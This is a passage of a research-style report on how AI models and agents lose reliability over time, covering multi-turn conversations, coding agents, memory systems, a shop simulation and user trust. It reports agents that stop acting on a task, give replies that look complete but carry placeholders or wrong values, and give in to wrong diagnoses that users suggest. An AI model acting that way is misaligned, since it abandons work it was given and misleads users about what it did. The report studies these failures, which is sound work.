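| What the user did | School maths | Database queries | Searching documents | Fixing software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole request at once | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Revealed details gradually | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Corrected details | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
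| Switched tasks | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Did all three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revealing details gradually lowered GPT-5.5's maths score by only 3 points. GPT-4.1's score fell by 21 points in the 2025 experiment, which took its maths problems from the same collection. The two set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that newer models cope much better with this difficulty. Progress is uneven, though, since the same kind of conversation lowered GPT-5.5's document search score by 19 points.

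Switching tasks hurt more on maths and database queries, perhaps because the model must discard only some of what it has read. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two new details but only 82% of the time after two switches. Restating the user's current wishes in every message raised GPT-5.5's success on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%, still short of the original 80%.

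The software results cover only 50 bugs, so the fall from 86% to 80% amounts to three bugs and could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by one bug and DeepSeek V3.2's did not fall, but GPT-5.1's dropped from 72% to zero. Several agents used up their limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on exploring the code, so the zero partly reflects that limit.

### Looking things up during a conversation

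Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the split-request experiment with such systems, using 750 questions that each required several facts. Across ten models and seven search methods, splitting the questions lowered the score by 5.1 points out of 100, or 11.7%. The gap between the best and worst runs grew by 47%.

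Conversation explains less of this drop than it seems to. Rewording the questions as lists of clues, all in one message, lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points across the seven methods. Spreading the clues over several messages then raised them by 0.6. Keyword search was the extreme case, losing 11.7 points to the rewording. It then regained 5.2 because each message triggered another search, which gave it another chance to find the right document.

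Those extra searches hid a loss in performance. When Handa and Azad compared pairs of conversations in which both versions of the question had turned up all the necessary documents, the split version still scored 11.6 points lower, so the models had trouble combining evidence that arrived at different times. The loss varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best overall, lost 5.4 points, and Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7.

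### Harder questions in medical conversations

A model's answers can also get worse during a conversation because the user's questions get harder. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 238 conversations between patients and verified medical professionals on a Reddit forum. The models answered the patients' questions in order, and GPT-4o graded each answer against the professional's reply. GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on the first question and 59 on the third, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72 to 47. After a wrong answer, GPT-5 got the next question wrong 39% of the time, compared with 6% after a correct one.

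Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline came from harder follow-up questions. To test whether early mistakes had caused the later ones, they replaced each model's earlier answers with the professional's own and asked the later questions again. GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, to 50, and Haiku's rose only to 51. A model may also get several questions in a row wrong because some patients' problems are difficult throughout.

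Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a different medical conversation, in which the user keeps suggesting new diagnoses. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, they gave 17 models multiple-choice questions and revealed the options gradually. Each model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. Each later message offered another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. On each of the three question sets, at least 14 of the 17 models did worse than when they saw all the options together.

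Compounding errors can produce this result even if the model handles every message equally well. A model that resists each wrong suggestion 90% of the time will resist three in a row only 73% of the time. If it would have picked the right answer 80% of the time when shown all the options at once, the conversation has made it less accurate.

Newer models were still vulnerable in some versions of the test. On clinical cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points of accuracy when the options came one by one instead of all at once. But when Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, so that the model should have rejected every option, its success rate fell by 29.5 points. A patient who suggests wrong diagnoses one at a time is more likely to get the model to agree with one than a patient who lists them all at once.

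### Programs that agents have to extend

In a software project, earlier decisions stay in the code, so an agent that takes a shortcut in the first week has to work around it in the tenth. Most coding tests don't measure this because they consist of one task and end when the agent finishes it.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems that grow in stages, with 196 stages, or checkpoints, in total. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. The agent must then add support for two more programming languages, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes and, finally, support for three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of it twice.

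At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its own existing code, but not the earlier conversation. It decides how to organise the program and never sees the tests. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints, or 14.8%. This standard is strict, because an agent that never fixes an early bug will fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 solved 55 checkpoints if only the tests for new requirements are counted. It passed the main-feature tests at 131 checkpoints, about two-thirds, so someone who tried only those features would usually have found a working program. The model dates from April 2026, and its successors may do better.

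Across the agents, the share of checkpoints that passed the main-feature tests fell from 65% at the start of a problem to 36% at the end. The drop could be due to degradation, but later requirements may also be harder to meet, even for an agent that starts with clean code.

Orlanski and colleagues therefore measured the code as well. Their first measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated. A function's cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which grows with every "if". They multiply this number by the square root of the function's length in lines to get its "mass". Erosion is then

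$$\frac{\text{mass of functions with complexity above 10}}{\text{mass of all functions}}.$$

A program with ten simple functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, has a total mass of $10\times4\times\sqrt{25}=200$ and no erosion. If the agent adds one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, that function has a mass of 160, and erosion rises to 160/360, or 44%. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated.

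Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model repeated nearly the same lines for each of the program's seven options instead of writing one piece of code to handle them all.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 human Python projects on GitHub. The agents' code had twice the average erosion (0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times the verbosity. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. It grew about five times as fast between checkpoints of the agents' code as between sampled versions of the typical human project.

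The last comparison is weak because its units differ. A checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small, new program, while the step between two sampled versions of a human project could be a minor fix or months of work on a mature program. The sample of human projects may also be skewed, if people tend to abandon projects whose code has become unmanageable. The finding that agents' code usually gets messier doesn't depend on these comparisons.

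Better instructions improved the code's initial quality more than they slowed its decline. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. For most of the models they tried, quality still declined at about the same rate from checkpoint to checkpoint, although GPT-5.4's code improved slightly over time.

The cleaner code was no more correct. GPT-5.5 solved 9.2% of checkpoints with the stricter instructions, compared with 14.8% without them. If messy code were the main reason for failures, tidying it should have helped. The extra instructions may have distracted the model, or messy code may cause failures only in projects longer than these, which had three to eight stages. For now, the test is good evidence that agents' code deteriorates, but not that this deterioration causes most of their failures.

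### New features that break old ones

In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly measured regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. They asked six models to write 542 short Python functions and then make the same seven changes to each, such as rejecting invalid inputs, accepting numbers written as text and storing earlier results for reuse. After every change, they reran the original tests.

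By the eighth turn, between 40% and 73% of the functions had lost some working behaviour, depending on the model. The average pass rate on the original tests fell from 90% to 72% for GPT-4o and from 76% to 32% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. These are old models, and current ones probably break a smaller share of functions.

GPT-4o's pass rate fell mostly at the start. It dropped by 14 points over the first two changes, stayed at about 75% for the next four, and lost another 2 points at the end. A steadily rising error rate would have produced small drops early and larger ones later. The kind of change mattered more than the length of the conversation, and requests for stricter checks or a wider range of inputs hurt the pass rate most.

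Of 384 failures classified by hand, 56% came from conflicts between new code and old requirements, and only 21% came from lost context. In the most common case, a new check for invalid inputs also rejected valid ones.

Such failures are easy to catch if someone reruns the old tests. Ma and colleagues automated this. Whenever a change lowered the pass rate, their software gave the model its last working version and let it try once more. With this method, DeepSeek-V3 finished at 87.9% instead of 75.8%, slightly above where it had started. The method checked the code with the same tests that determined the final score, an advantage most projects lack. A user without tests would have to notice the broken feature first.

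### Memory over many sessions

A language model doesn't retain earlier conversations by itself. The scaffold has to save something from each session and add the relevant parts to the model's context later. The stored material keeps changing even if the model stays the same.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems with a benchmark called AgingBench. Each agent went through 50 simulated sessions on subjects such as research papers, household budgets or software projects. At ten points, the researchers asked about facts from earlier sessions. They compared answers to the same set of questions at different times, so harder questions can't explain a decline. This makes the results much cleaner evidence of degradation than the coding tests.

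The memory systems failed in different ways. Some dropped facts when they shortened their notes. Others still had the right fact but returned a similar one, such as another person's budget. Some kept both the old and new versions of a fact and answered with the old one. The table shows five of the systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Facts missing after 50 sessions | Accuracy lost to similar entries (points) | Changed facts answered with an old value |
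|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the full history (Naive RAG) | 0% | 37 | 54% |
| Searchable items written by the model (MemoryOS) | 0% | 22 | 85% |
| Searchable items written by the model (SimpleMem) | 0% | 11 | 9% |
| Digest that the model keeps rewriting (Consolidating) | 97% | 17 | 4% |
| Notes that the model manages itself (Self-managed) | 9% | 3 | 6% |

A stronger model helped only with the work it did itself. With self-managed notes, the older GPT-4o-mini lost 76% of the facts, while GPT-6 Luna lost only 9%. With a search of the full history, similar entries lowered both models' accuracy by 37 points, because even a better model can't use a fact that the search doesn't return. A newer model could also do worse. With the rewritten digest, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. Replacing the model partway through could therefore erase facts that a rewritten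 memory had kept until then.

Haiku 5.5 showed little decay with two memory systems. It lost only 1% of the facts with self-managed notes and none with SimpleMem, and its other losses with these systems were 6% or less. But the 50 sessions totaled only about 122,000 tokens, which an assistant in daily use could exceed within weeks.

The questions were also easier than real work, because each one named the fact it was asking for. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked for something that depended on the fact, such as an email to "my gym", accuracy fell in all the systems they tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, but the agent had left out the detail, inserted a placeholder or used the wrong value. The agent asked the user for help in only a minority of the failed replies.

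### Running a shop for a year

An agent can remember its instructions and still stop doing the job properly. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, with products and demand based on 98,843 real listings from a Chinese wholesale site. The agents could act twice a day, choosing products, setting prices and managing cash. Some consequences, such as refunds and bad reviews, took time to appear. Eight models ran the shop three times in each of two scaffolds.

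The best combination of model and scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, finished with an average of 59,460 yuan. That was 27.3% of the 217,610 yuan averaged by three people with no experience of online selling. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules.

Many agents gradually stopped working. In the simpler scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max took action in 68% of its turns in the first quarter of the year but only 23% in the last. By then it mostly reacted to suppliers' problems and did little to look for new products. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 turns.

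Other agents acted on false assumptions for months. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Each product in the simulation had its own demand, so removing products only lost sales, but the agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots in its shop with 83 days to go.

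Fading activity doesn't fully explain the gap between the agents and people. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active all year in the simpler scaffold but finished with 40,890 yuan, less than it made in Hermes, where its activity eventually declined. Qwen3.7-Max earned the most of any agent despite long inactive periods, though its three Hermes runs varied widely. The fixed-rule program acted every day but made only 24,480 yuan. Shi and colleagues also found that people adapted better to the seasons and moved on to more expensive products as their cash grew. Some of the agents' shortfall therefore came from poor decisions throughout the year.

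The timing of the decline also differed between models. In Hermes, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in nearly all its turns for the first nine months, then in only 81% and 77% of them in the last two months. A six-month trial would have missed this decline.

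## Why do opinions of an AI tool change after the first weeks?

A user who praises a coding agent in January and calls it useless in March may be right both times. The novelty may have worn off, the user may have moved on to harder work, or the provider may have changed the system. Opinions also improve, often because people learn what a tool does well and how to ask for it. These causes all take effect over time, so ratings alone can't distinguish them, but other observations can.

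| Cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The novelty fades | Ratings or use fall, but the same tasks succeed as often as before. New users still rate the tool highly. |
| The user gains skill | Experienced users succeed more often than newcomers at the same tasks with the same version. |
| The user tries harder tasks | Overall success falls, but success at each level of difficulty stays the same. |
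| The provider changes the system | From a certain date, old prompts give different results, for new and experienced users alike. |

The simplest check is to save some early tasks and rerun them later, but regression to the mean can distort the result. System B has an 80% success rate, so if a user saves ten tasks that it solved, it will solve about eight on a second run and seem to have got worse. If the user instead saves ten tasks that it failed, it will still solve about eight and seem to have improved greatly.

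A random sample of tasks avoids both mistakes, but it has to be large. With 20 tasks, each run once, System B's score will differ by chance by 20 points or more between two dates about one time in six.

### Does the novelty wear off?

The novelty effect is a change in people's ratings or use of a tool that occurs because the tool is new and fades as it becomes familiar. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) cites earlier research in which health trackers and smart speakers lost their appeal, while some game-like learning systems kept theirs. People tend to concentrate harder on something new and put up with more trial and error. To detect the effect, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly until well after the tool has become familiar. Most studies of AI writing and design tools are too short to do this because they consist of one session of 30 to 60 minutes.

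Long and colleagues followed 12 computer science researchers, most of them PhD students, for three weeks. The participants used a GPT-4 tool to write "hooks", the opening posts of Twitter threads that explain a technical subject to the public. The tool worked in seven steps, moving from everyday examples of the subject to an anecdote and then a draft. Participants could edit the instructions it sent to GPT-4. Each participant wrote ten hooks in ten sessions of about 20 minutes. After each session, they rated the tool's usefulness out of 7.

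Eleven of the 12 participants came to feel that they fully understood the tool, after an average of 4.27 sessions, or nearly an hour and a half of use. Usefulness ratings averaged 5.47 out of 7 before that point and 6.32 after it. The paper calls this a 12.1% improvement, which is the 0.85-point rise divided by the maximum rating.

Most of the gain seems to have come from learning to adapt the tool. Ratings rose from 5.07 to 5.87 for editing the instructions and from 3.44 to 4.30 for the notes and bookmarks, but hardly changed for the seven steps. Participants also judged 86% of their later hooks to be accurate and unbiased, compared with 68% of earlier ones.

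The rise from the first session was smaller. The average rating was already 5.82 then, so familiarity added about half a point. Ratings must have dipped after that session before they recovered.

One participant may account for part of the dip. This person worked on theoretical subjects with few everyday examples and never felt familiar with the tool, so all ten of their sessions counted as "before". If their ratings averaged 3, the others' early ratings averaged about 6.0 and rose by only about 0.3 points with familiarity. The study also had no group that wrote hooks without the tool, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

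Any loss of novelty was smaller than the gain from learning, at least over about three hours of use. This is a safer conclusion than Long and colleagues' claim that there was no novelty effect.

In an experiment with an older chatbot, by contrast, participants' ratings fell over three weeks. According to Tilburg University, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis investigated whether people could become friends with Mitsuku, a four-time winner of the Loebner Prize for chatbots. More than 100 people, mostly students, talked to it every other day.

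The two results are compatible. Mitsuku came before ChatGPT and offered only conversation, so users who noticed its limits had little else to value. The hook-writing tool helped with a job that stayed difficult, and its users could correct its mistakes. Neither result is a good guide to how long a current agent's novelty lasts.

People may use an AI tool less because the novelty has faded, or because they have learned which jobs it suits. Heavy use is also hard to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes for loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use. Lonelier people may have used it more, and the experiment did not measure whether heavier users came to like the chatbot more or less.

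### Do experienced users get better results?

The largest comparison of new and experienced users comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week of February 2026, drawn from its Claude.ai chat service and its API, which other software uses to access Claude. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users.

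Experienced users might have chosen easier tasks, so Anthropic also compared people within narrow task categories, such as financial analysis of a particular company. The gap fell to about 3 points, and was about 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country. A change to the system can't explain the gap, because the data cover a single week and the last comparison adjusts for the model.

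Experienced users also brought more demanding work. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost one year for each extra year since sign-up. People who joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. They were more likely to refine an answer with Claude over several messages than to hand over the whole job.

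This fits the idea that people learn to use AI better, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it may have missed errors that appeared only when someone used the answer. The experienced and new users were also different people, so the early adopters may have been better at using AI from the start, and Anthropic could not see those who had tried Claude and left.

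### How dropout flatters later ratings

When dissatisfied people leave, the average rating rises even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 100 people try a tool, and half rate it 6 out of 7 while the other half rate it 3. The average is 4.5. If five of the satisfied users and 40 of the dissatisfied ones leave within a month, the remaining 55 users give an average of

$$\frac{45\times6+10\times3}{55}\approx5.5.$$

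The company could report that its users had grown to like the product, although every one of them gave the same rating as before.

Dropout could also produce a gap like the one in Anthropic's data. Suppose half of new users succeed 60% of the time and the other half 40%, for an average of 50%. If 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are still there six months later, the remaining users will average 55%, 5 points higher than new users, even though no one has learned anything. Less uneven dropout could still account for part of the gap.

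To keep dropout from distorting the results, researchers can compare each person's later ratings with their earlier ones and question people who have left. Long and colleagues lost only one of their 13 participants, who left after the first day for personal reasons, so dropout hardly affected their ratings. But they offered $150 for finishing, and an unpaid user might have abandoned the tool. A study of ordinary use would have to count such departures as results, since leaving is often the clearest sign that someone's opinion has changed.

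### When the tasks get harder

People who trust a tool with small jobs usually try bigger ones next. Anthropic found in January 2026 that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports success rates of about 60% for API tasks that would take under an hour and 45% for those that would take over five hours. A customer who moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones could see failures rise from about 40% to 55% even though Claude had not changed.

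As tasks got longer, the success rate fell much more slowly in the chat service than through the API. Anthropic estimated that it would reach 50% on tasks that would take a person about 19 hours in chat, compared with 3.5 hours through the API. The company attributes this to people being able to correct Claude as it works in a chat. People also choose which tasks to bring to a chat, so the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways. Still, a user who moves from chatting with a model to letting it work alone may lose some reliability that came from their own corrections.

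According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation, but sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks for agents. A user who complains that Claude "used to get this right" may therefore be comparing two different kinds of work.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

In spring 2023 many ChatGPT users became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions that OpenAI had released in March and June of that year. Because OpenAI still offered both, the researchers could give them the same prompts. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

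| Task | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions that require several facts, through a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The code results show how the same update can look like a decline or an improvement, depending on how people use the code. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, although the prompt asked for only code. A company whose software ran the output directly would have seen GPT-4's code fail much more often, while a programmer who copied out the code by hand would have found it worked more often. The test had only 50 problems, so the rise from 52% to 70% amounts to nine more solutions.

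The search agent, by contrast, improved. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but didn't give it in the format the agent needed, so the agent returned an error.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in a model's behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. A model gets most of its abilities from its initial training, and later adjustments can bring them out or suppress them. They also noticed that every number in the first version of the prime test was prime. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version usually guessed "prime" and the June version "not prime", so both were poor at the task.

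Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers, which produced the scores in the table. If the March version had always guessed "prime", it would have scored 50% on this set, not 84%. The findings probably disagree because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors. Most non-primes in the new test were divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could spot many of these. It probably had some skill at the easy cases and guessed at the hard ones.

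The June version had mostly stopped working through the problem. Both versions received a prompt to think step by step, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. The June version may still have been able to reason about primes, but the prompt no longer got it to do so.

In this report's terms, GPT-4's reliability with that prompt fell, but its capability may not have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this distinction doesn't help users much, since they still have to find new prompts or repair software that depended on the old behaviour. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes learning to trust a behaviour that then "changes without you knowing".

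A model's answers can vary by chance even when the model hasn't changed. When Chen and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed between runs. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

Customers can sometimes avoid such changes by choosing a dated version, but the provider may withdraw it later. Undated names offer less protection. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 under the same name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

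### Were the users who complained right?

In 2023, OpenAI denied that it had made GPT-4 "dumber". Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, suggested that people notice more problems the more they use a model, according to the German broadcaster DW. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off, but criticised OpenAI for changing the system without explaining how.

Welinder's explanation, that people notice more problems as they use a model more, works even if their standards stay the same. If a model fails 2% of the time, someone who has used it ten times has an 18% chance of having seen a failure, and someone who has used it 200 times has a 98% chance. The second user knows more about the model's reliability, even though the model hasn't changed. But greater use can't explain why the June version answered identical prompts differently, so both sides of the 2023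 argument were partly right.

In August 2025, users of Claude began reporting worse answers, and this time the provider confirmed three bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems first looked like normal variation. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software skip the most likely next token.

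Willison quotes Anthropic's denial that it ever lowered quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records that the company had found the causes and taken steps to address each by 12 September, and that it closed the incident five days later. Because the bugs were intermittent, two people could have used the same model on the same day and reasonably disagreed about whether it had got worse.

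A month later, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests of successive versions of the Codex software, and of two months of changes to its instructions, showed no decline.

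People had also changed how they used Codex. More sessions used compaction, in which the agent summarises a long conversation, clears it and continues from the summary. In the team's tests, results got worse with each compaction in a session. Users were connecting more tools to Codex, and the team recommended simpler set-ups. Average session length had stayed fairly steady, so longer conversations alone probably didn't cause the complaints.

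In spring 2026 Anthropic confirmed another wave of complaints, this time about its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays had made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that affected sessions after an hour of inactivity. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but instead did so at every turn, so Claude forgot why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
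- On 16 April it told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made its coding worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

Customers who used the same models through the API did not have these problems. Willison (2026) points out that the fault was in the scaffold. Even a careful test of the models alone would have shown no decline.

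Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and other experimental changes hid it from many of the company's staff. The limit on length passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop. An individual has little chance of detecting a change that small. If a success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 3,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% confidence level.

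These cases are a good reason to take a sudden wave of complaints seriously, especially when many users describe the same symptom. But they don't show how often such complaints are right, because companies are more likely to publish a long investigation when they have found a problem, and nobody has counted the waves of complaints that had no cause in the system. Even in the confirmed cases, some of the people who complained had probably just run into an ordinary failure.

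### Low opinions go out of date too

A user who gives up on a tool still judges it by the version they last tried. With Chen and colleagues' search agent, GPT-4 failed on nearly every question in March 2023 but answered more than a third correctly by June. Someone who gave up on it in March would not have known it had improved.

The change can be much larger when a provider releases new models. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

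In March it was correct to say that AI models could not do these tasks, but by November it no longer was. The two November scores differed by 30 points because of the scaffold, so even a current judgment of Astra depends on which scaffold was used. A higher score on one test doesn't mean that a model has improved equally at everything, but it is a good reason to retry tasks that an earlier model failed.

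The Liquid AI engineer revised a harsh view of Devin only after using it again. A company that rejects a product after a trial is less likely to try it again if it records only the verdict. If it also records the date, the model version and the tasks that failed, a colleague could repeat the trial after the next major release, running each task several times, to check whether the old objection still holds.

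## How does trust respond to experience with errors?

Experiments seem to contradict each other on how errors affect trust. In some, people who saw a system fail early went on distrusting it after it improved. In others, people kept following an adviser that had been wrong every time. Either reaction can preserve a mistaken first impression, one that is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

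### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person could come to harm. An agent here is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a system's output. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on, and someone in a hurry may use a summary they don't much trust.

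Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how often it is right. Too much trust leads to what Lee and See call misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

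System A always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, so a user who puts 80% trust in it on every task is well calibrated on average but can't tell which results to check. Lee and See use "specificity" for how far trust distinguishes between the parts or functions of a system, and "resolution" for how much trust changes when the system's capability changes.

### Insect experts who saw the mistakes first

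Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether the order of a system's mistakes matters. Participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a label that appeared to come from an image classifier. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves, 19 of them right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Of the 111 people in the analysis, 55 had experience of entomology, including at least a year of university courses, and the rest knew little about insects. Participants judged whether each label was right and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

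The order made no significant difference to the novices. In both orders, they trusted the classifier far more than its accuracy warranted and overestimated that accuracy. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution, because it hardly changed when the classifier went from always right to always wrong.

The experts did notice the change in accuracy. The 28 who saw the right labels first began with high trust and then lowered it, as 21 of them explained afterwards. The 27 who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust and ended with only slightly more. Eight of them said their trust had grown, 11 said they had never trusted the system, and five said their trust had fallen, although the labels had improved. One wrote that the accuracy "got much better towards the end", but that the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous".

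Experts who saw the classifier's mistakes first gave lower estimates of its accuracy at the end of the experiment, even though all the experts had by then seen the same 40 labels. This is better evidence of a bias than their average trust during the experiment, which was also much lower when the mistakes came first. Average trust would differ between the two orders even without a bias. If someone's trust always equalled the share of correct labels so far, it would average 80% over the eight ratings when the correct labels came first and 17% when the mistakes came first, but it would end at 47.5% in both cases.

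The experiment gives little evidence of how long such distrust lasts, because it took only about 20 minutes. The order was also extreme. A classifier that is right 47.5% of the time has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 19 labels in a row right, so few users will see such a sequence unless the system changes.

### Trust after each mistake

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) used a more natural mix of successes and failures. Its 75 participants each saw 150 pictures, followed by 40 pairs of pictures. For each pair, they chose the picture they had seen before, received a suggestion from an automated aid and could then change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

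| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. Yang and colleagues describe this pattern as a negativity bias, but when a system is usually right, a failure should change people's minds more than a success. An ordinary running average behaves the same way. If an aid has been right 15 times out of 20, one more success raises its 75% success rate by 1.2 percentage points, and one more failure lowers it by 3.6.

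The mistakes also did no lasting damage to trust here. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

People responded less sensibly to the outcome of each trial. When their first answer was right, their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points if they followed its wrong advice but by only 3.7 if they ignored it, although the aid had made the same mistake. People partly forgive errors that do no harm, so a user who catches most of an agent's mistakes may trust it more than its record justifies and later give it work that nobody checks.

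### Advisers that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues studied what people do as well as how much trust they report. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, each in a chat of up to five minutes. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four chats, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

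The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth chat. The column headings describe the adviser's record in the first four chats.

| Experiment | Did people learn the correct answers? | Confidence in their own fifth answer | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4.5) | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (GPT-4.5) | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
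| 3 (GPT-4.5) | Yes | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (GPT-4.5) | No | High | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (GPT-5) | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 (another person) | Yes | High | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each chat. They relied less on advisers with worse records, but 61% still followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. In the second experiment, 128 students never saw the correct answers, and the adviser's record made almost no difference.

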